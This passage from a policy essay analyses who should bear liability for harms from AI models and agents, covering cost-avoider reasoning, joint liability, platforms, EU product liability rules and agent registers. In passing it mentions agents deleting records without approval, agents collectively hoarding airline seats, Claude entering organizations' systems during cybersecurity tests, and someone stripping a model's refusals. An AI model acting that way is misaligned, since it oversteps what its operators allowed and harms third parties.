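Contracts can make the mismatch worse. Cobbe and colleagues write that large AI providers offer most customers standard terms that disclaim responsibility for the results and let the provider change or withdraw the service. They criticized a draft of the EU's AI Act for a similar problem. Under that draft, a small company that put an AI service to an unintended use could have become responsible for how someone else had trained and tested the model.

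Cobbe and colleagues propose finding out who actually controls each part of the supply chain and holding that party accountable for it. European courts have taken roughly this approach to personal data. Several companies can be responsible for different stages of processing, and the facts outweigh their contracts. The principle is sensible, but Cobbe and colleagues offer no concrete way to apply it to AI. Three years later, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the evidence as relatively underdeveloped on how companies in these chains depend on each other.

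### The cheapest cost avoider

Around 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a more practical test. The law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, known as the *cheapest cost avoider*. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

Suppose 20 companies use a model with the same flaw. Each can protect itself for $30,000, or $600,000 if they all do. The developer can spend $200,000 to repair the flaw for everyone. If nobody acts, the expected loss is $25,000 per company, or $500,000 in total.

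| Who bears the losses | What they would do | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 20 companies | Nothing, because $30,000 is too much to pay to avoid a $25,000 loss | $500,000 |
| The developer | Repair the flaw | $200,000 |

The developer should therefore bear the losses. In theory, the companies could pay it only $10,000 each to make the repair. But they may not know one another, and each would rather let the other 19 pay.

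Now suppose the flaw causes harm only when a company lets its AI agent delete records without approval. Four of the 20 companies do so, and each can expect to lose $125,000. The total expected loss is still $500,000, but the developer cannot see what permissions its customers have given their agents. It could spend $200,000 to stop the model from deleting anything for any customer. That would remove a feature worth $10,000 to each of the 20 companies, bringing the total cost to $400,000.

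Each of the four companies at risk can require approval for deletions for $30,000, or $120,000 in total. Each has good reason to do so because it saves $95,000. The companies are now the cheapest cost avoiders, if they know about the flaw. If the developer can warn all its customers for $20,000, the best solution costs $140,000 and requires both the developer and the companies to act. The developer should be accountable if it fails to warn its customers, as should any company that ignores the warning.

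Legislators will not have such exact figures. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that a court need only ask who was best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. Even so, the test can produce unfair results. Patients might be able to check their own labels more cheaply than a pharmacy could, but few people would make a poisoned patient bear the cost. The cheapest cost avoider may also be a small company that cannot pay for the harm.

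### The developer or the company that approves the action

The argument for holding developers accountable for their models' mistakes is that developers know the most about the models, one repair can protect every customer, and there are few frontier developers to supervise. The first version of the cost example supports this argument, which is weakest when the danger depends on local facts.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* gives the example of an agent that sends documents to an outside law firm. The model's developer cannot tell whether the company has approved the firm, whether the receiving account is personal, or whether anyone authorized the transfer. Similarly, a change to a payment system may look to the developer like an ordinary command, while the company knows it could interrupt sales.

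The paper would therefore give the final say over a high-impact action to the organization that authorizes it and bears the consequences. It accepts that developers need strong authority over model releases, because they may see signs of a catastrophic capability before any customer can. It also suggests that developers could set minimum safeguards for all companies in case some are careless, and each company would make its own decisions above that minimum.

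The division between releasing a model and approving an action is useful. The paper's wider comparison is less persuasive. The deploying company rates higher than the other arrangement on five of six criteria, but the ratings are the author's own, and several of the criteria concern what businesses need rather than what protects outsiders. The author also works for a private company, and the paper recommends a particular system for recording approvals.

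A bigger difficulty is that the organization approving an action often does not bear its consequences. A gas station that lets software set its prices keeps the extra profit while drivers pay more. Holding the station accountable would require making it bear that cost.

Formal authority can also hide a lack of control, as it did for the Air France pilots. The same paper cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Giving these officers the final say would help only if they could also see what the systems were doing and stop them.

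No one approves the combined result of many separate actions. For example, passengers may each authorize an agent to hold four seats without anyone approving the thousands of empty seats that result.

### Everyone who contributed

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility across a supply chain according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. It argues that holding one party responsible for the whole makes no sense when several have contributed.

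This describes many AI failures better than blaming a single company does. But the four measures can conflict, as when a developer contributed most to a flaw that only the deployer knew about. Companies may also take fewer precautions if each expects the others to act, and a victim could wait years for a court to decide each company's share.

*Joint and several liability* lets a victim collect full damages from any party found liable. Suppose a court awards an injured patient $1 million and finds the model's developer 60% responsible, a software vendor 30% and a pharmacy 10%. The patient can collect the full $1 million from the pharmacy, which can then try to recover $900,000 from the other two. If the vendor is bankrupt, the developer and the pharmacy have to absorb its $300,000 share. The patient would lose that money if each company owed only its own share.

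A company with 10% of the responsibility could end up paying for the whole loss. That is unfair to the pharmacy, but otherwise the loss would fall on a patient who had no responsibility. The companies can also prepare by choosing suppliers that carry insurance. The arrangement works less well when thousands of agents contribute tiny amounts, because recovering each share would cost more than the share is worth.

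According to the online law journal Jotwell's review of Cobbe and colleagues' article, the problem of many hands has led some people to go further and argue for strict liability and enterprise liability. Strict liability means that a victim does not have to prove carelessness, and enterprise liability means that a business answers for harm its operations cause.

### The operator of a shared platform

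A marketplace is easy for regulators to find, and it may be able to see all the agents that use it, slow them down and exclude the worst offenders. One price limit at Amazon, for example, could have protected every listing, not only the two booksellers'. This is the best argument for holding platforms accountable for hazards that arise between their users.

A platform that risks paying for every bad interaction may exclude small or unfamiliar companies, even if their agents are safe, and may demand more data than it needs. Cobbe and colleagues are concerned that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold important positions in many supply chains, and a duty to police other companies could strengthen those positions. They also note that some services are easy to replace and have little effect on the outcome. A company that only rents out storage should not be held responsible for a price spiral it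 could not see.

A platform should therefore be accountable for hazards that it can observe and stop through its own rules. This covers much of the second tier of governance but not the open internet.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's preamble says that courts should treat AI developers as manufacturers. Each member country has to write the rules into its own law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet presented a bill to parliament.

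An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, they may only have to show that it is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

Several companies can be liable for the same damage, including the maker of the product, the maker of a defective component, a company that sells the product under its own name, and one that substantially modifies it without the maker's consent. Courts can hold them jointly and severally liable. None can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, so the disclaimers that Cobbe and colleagues describe would matter only when the companies divide the cost of compensation among themselves.

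Suppose a patient in Europe takes the wrong dose because of a label from an unstaffed pharmacy machine. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the patient could sue the machine's maker and, if the AI model was a defective component, the model's developer. The developer would not be liable if it could prove that the defect came from the machine's design. If the pharmacy chain only bought the machine and chose to run it without a pharmacist, it might not be liable under the directive, and the patient would have to rely on national law to hold it responsible. The directive's unit of analysis is the product, so it does not always cover faults in how the product is deployed.

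The directive requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with the one in question. A company that sells a shopping agent must therefore allow for the presence of other agents. But if every product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, none is defective, and the directive makes nobody liable for harm the products cause together.

The types of damage covered limit the directive even more. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to personal property or data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this gap with the example of JPMorgan, which leaves clients to bear losses from an AI agent. Drivers who overpaid for gas and investors who lost money in a crash could not claim under the directive. The organizations whose systems Claude entered during the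 cybersecurity tests could not claim either, because only individuals can. The stranger who removed a model's refusals would probably escape liability too, since the directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business.

The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wants a law that also covers testing and development. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, incidents with AI agents have made testing and development a current concern.

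Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act does little for victims, because it aims to prevent harm and does not give them a right to compensation. The phone charger comparison, however, fits some of the hardest cases poorly, because a single charger can explode, while an AI agent that holds a few spare seats does noticeable harm only if many others do the same.

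### Finding someone to sue

None of these rules helps a victim who cannot find the responsible party. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that a business must normally register an address for receiving legal papers. An AI agent that spends several days buying goods and signing contracts may have no such address. Hadfield proposes a public register that would link each agent to a person or company accountable for it.

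She also proposes a separate register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much computation and data they used, what tests they ran, and what risks they knew about, but they would not have to pass any test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered and could face penalties if they did not, so the government would not have to find every unregistered model itself. Anyone dealing with an agent could have a similar duty.

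If a model or agent proved dangerous, officials could suspend its registration, and law-abiding customers would stop using it. This "off-switch" would help regulators both control the system and identify who is accountable for it. But if 500 hospitals relied on one model, a suspension could stop all their systems at once. Officials would need a way to limit some uses while others continued, and hospitals would need a backup.

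The switch would be much weaker for models with published weights, because a company that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers does not contact the developer each time. Hadfield leaves open whether such internal use should require a check.

Registration does not settle who should pay either. Hadfield thinks the law may eventually allow agents to own property and defend lawsuits themselves, as corporations do. Agents would then need assets or insurance. Otherwise, an owner could give an agent $10,000, let it take million-dollar risks, and keep the profits if things went well.

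The EU's directive includes a simpler way to find a defendant. An injured person who cannot identify a liable company in the EU can ask the product's distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable unless it names such a company, or its own supplier, within a month. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace. This works for a product bought in a shop, but a passenger stranded by other people's agents has never bought anything from those agents' makers.

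### Assigning four failures

We can combine the three tests for a unit with the distinction between control and accountability. The first test gives the narrowest unit that contains the causes.

| | Login flaw in 60 coding assistants | Wrong labels from an unstaffed pharmacy | Death in Tempe | Seats that agents hold but never use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowest unit containing the causes | Model lineage | Deployment | Firm | Multi-firm system |
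| Can someone inside it act in time? | Yes, if the developer finds the flaw before attackers do | Yes, the chain can stop its machines at once | Yes, Uber's managers had months | In part, because each airline can limit holds on its own flights |
| Can a regulator define its boundary? | Yes, if developers record which models descend from which | Yes | Yes | Barely, because its members change every day |
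| Best control point | The developer's repair and warning, then each company's update | A check on every label before a patient receives the drug | Managers' decisions about staffing and testing | A limit on the seats each passenger can hold across all airlines |
| Who should answer | The developer for the flaw; any company that ignores the warning for later losses | The chain, which should be able to recover some of the cost if the machine or model was defective | Uber, and the operator for her own inattention | Nobody yet for the combined effect |
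| Does an existing party have enough reach? | Yes, unless the weights are public | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these assignments depend on the facts of the case. If the pharmacy's supplier had promised that the machine needed no pharmacist, the supplier should answer for more of the harm. In Tempe, the operator could have prevented the death by watching the road, so she met the conditions for control at that moment, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention.

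If the login flaw is in a model with public weights, the developer has no list of people to warn, but a website that hosts copies could attach a warning to each copy it recognizes.

The airline case is the clearest example of what Reid and colleagues call a risk that falls to no existing actor. One airline could charge for holding a seat, but passengers might switch to rivals that did not. If the airlines agreed on a charge, a competition authority might see it as price fixing.

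A government could close part of this gap by imposing the charge itself. If it charged $5 for each of the 3,000 seats released in the four-airline example, the agents' owners would pay $15,000 in total, split according to how much each had contributed. Each airline can count the releases on its own flights, so nobody would have to match passengers across companies. The money could help stranded passengers. The EU's directive already lets countries set up compensation schemes for injured people who have nobody to sue, preferably without using public money.

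The charge would have to be high enough to stop the agents without punishing people who have a good reason to change their plans. Someone would have to adjust it and answer for the results.

This solution works only if each airline can see a sign of the problem on its own flights. When gas stations' pricing programs have learned to keep prices high, there may be no such sign, because each station's prices look normal on their own. In that case, a legislature would have to follow Thompson's advice and name an overseer in advance. The overseer would need the right to see every station's prices and to order changes to the software. Without those powers, it would take the blame for high prices it could not change.
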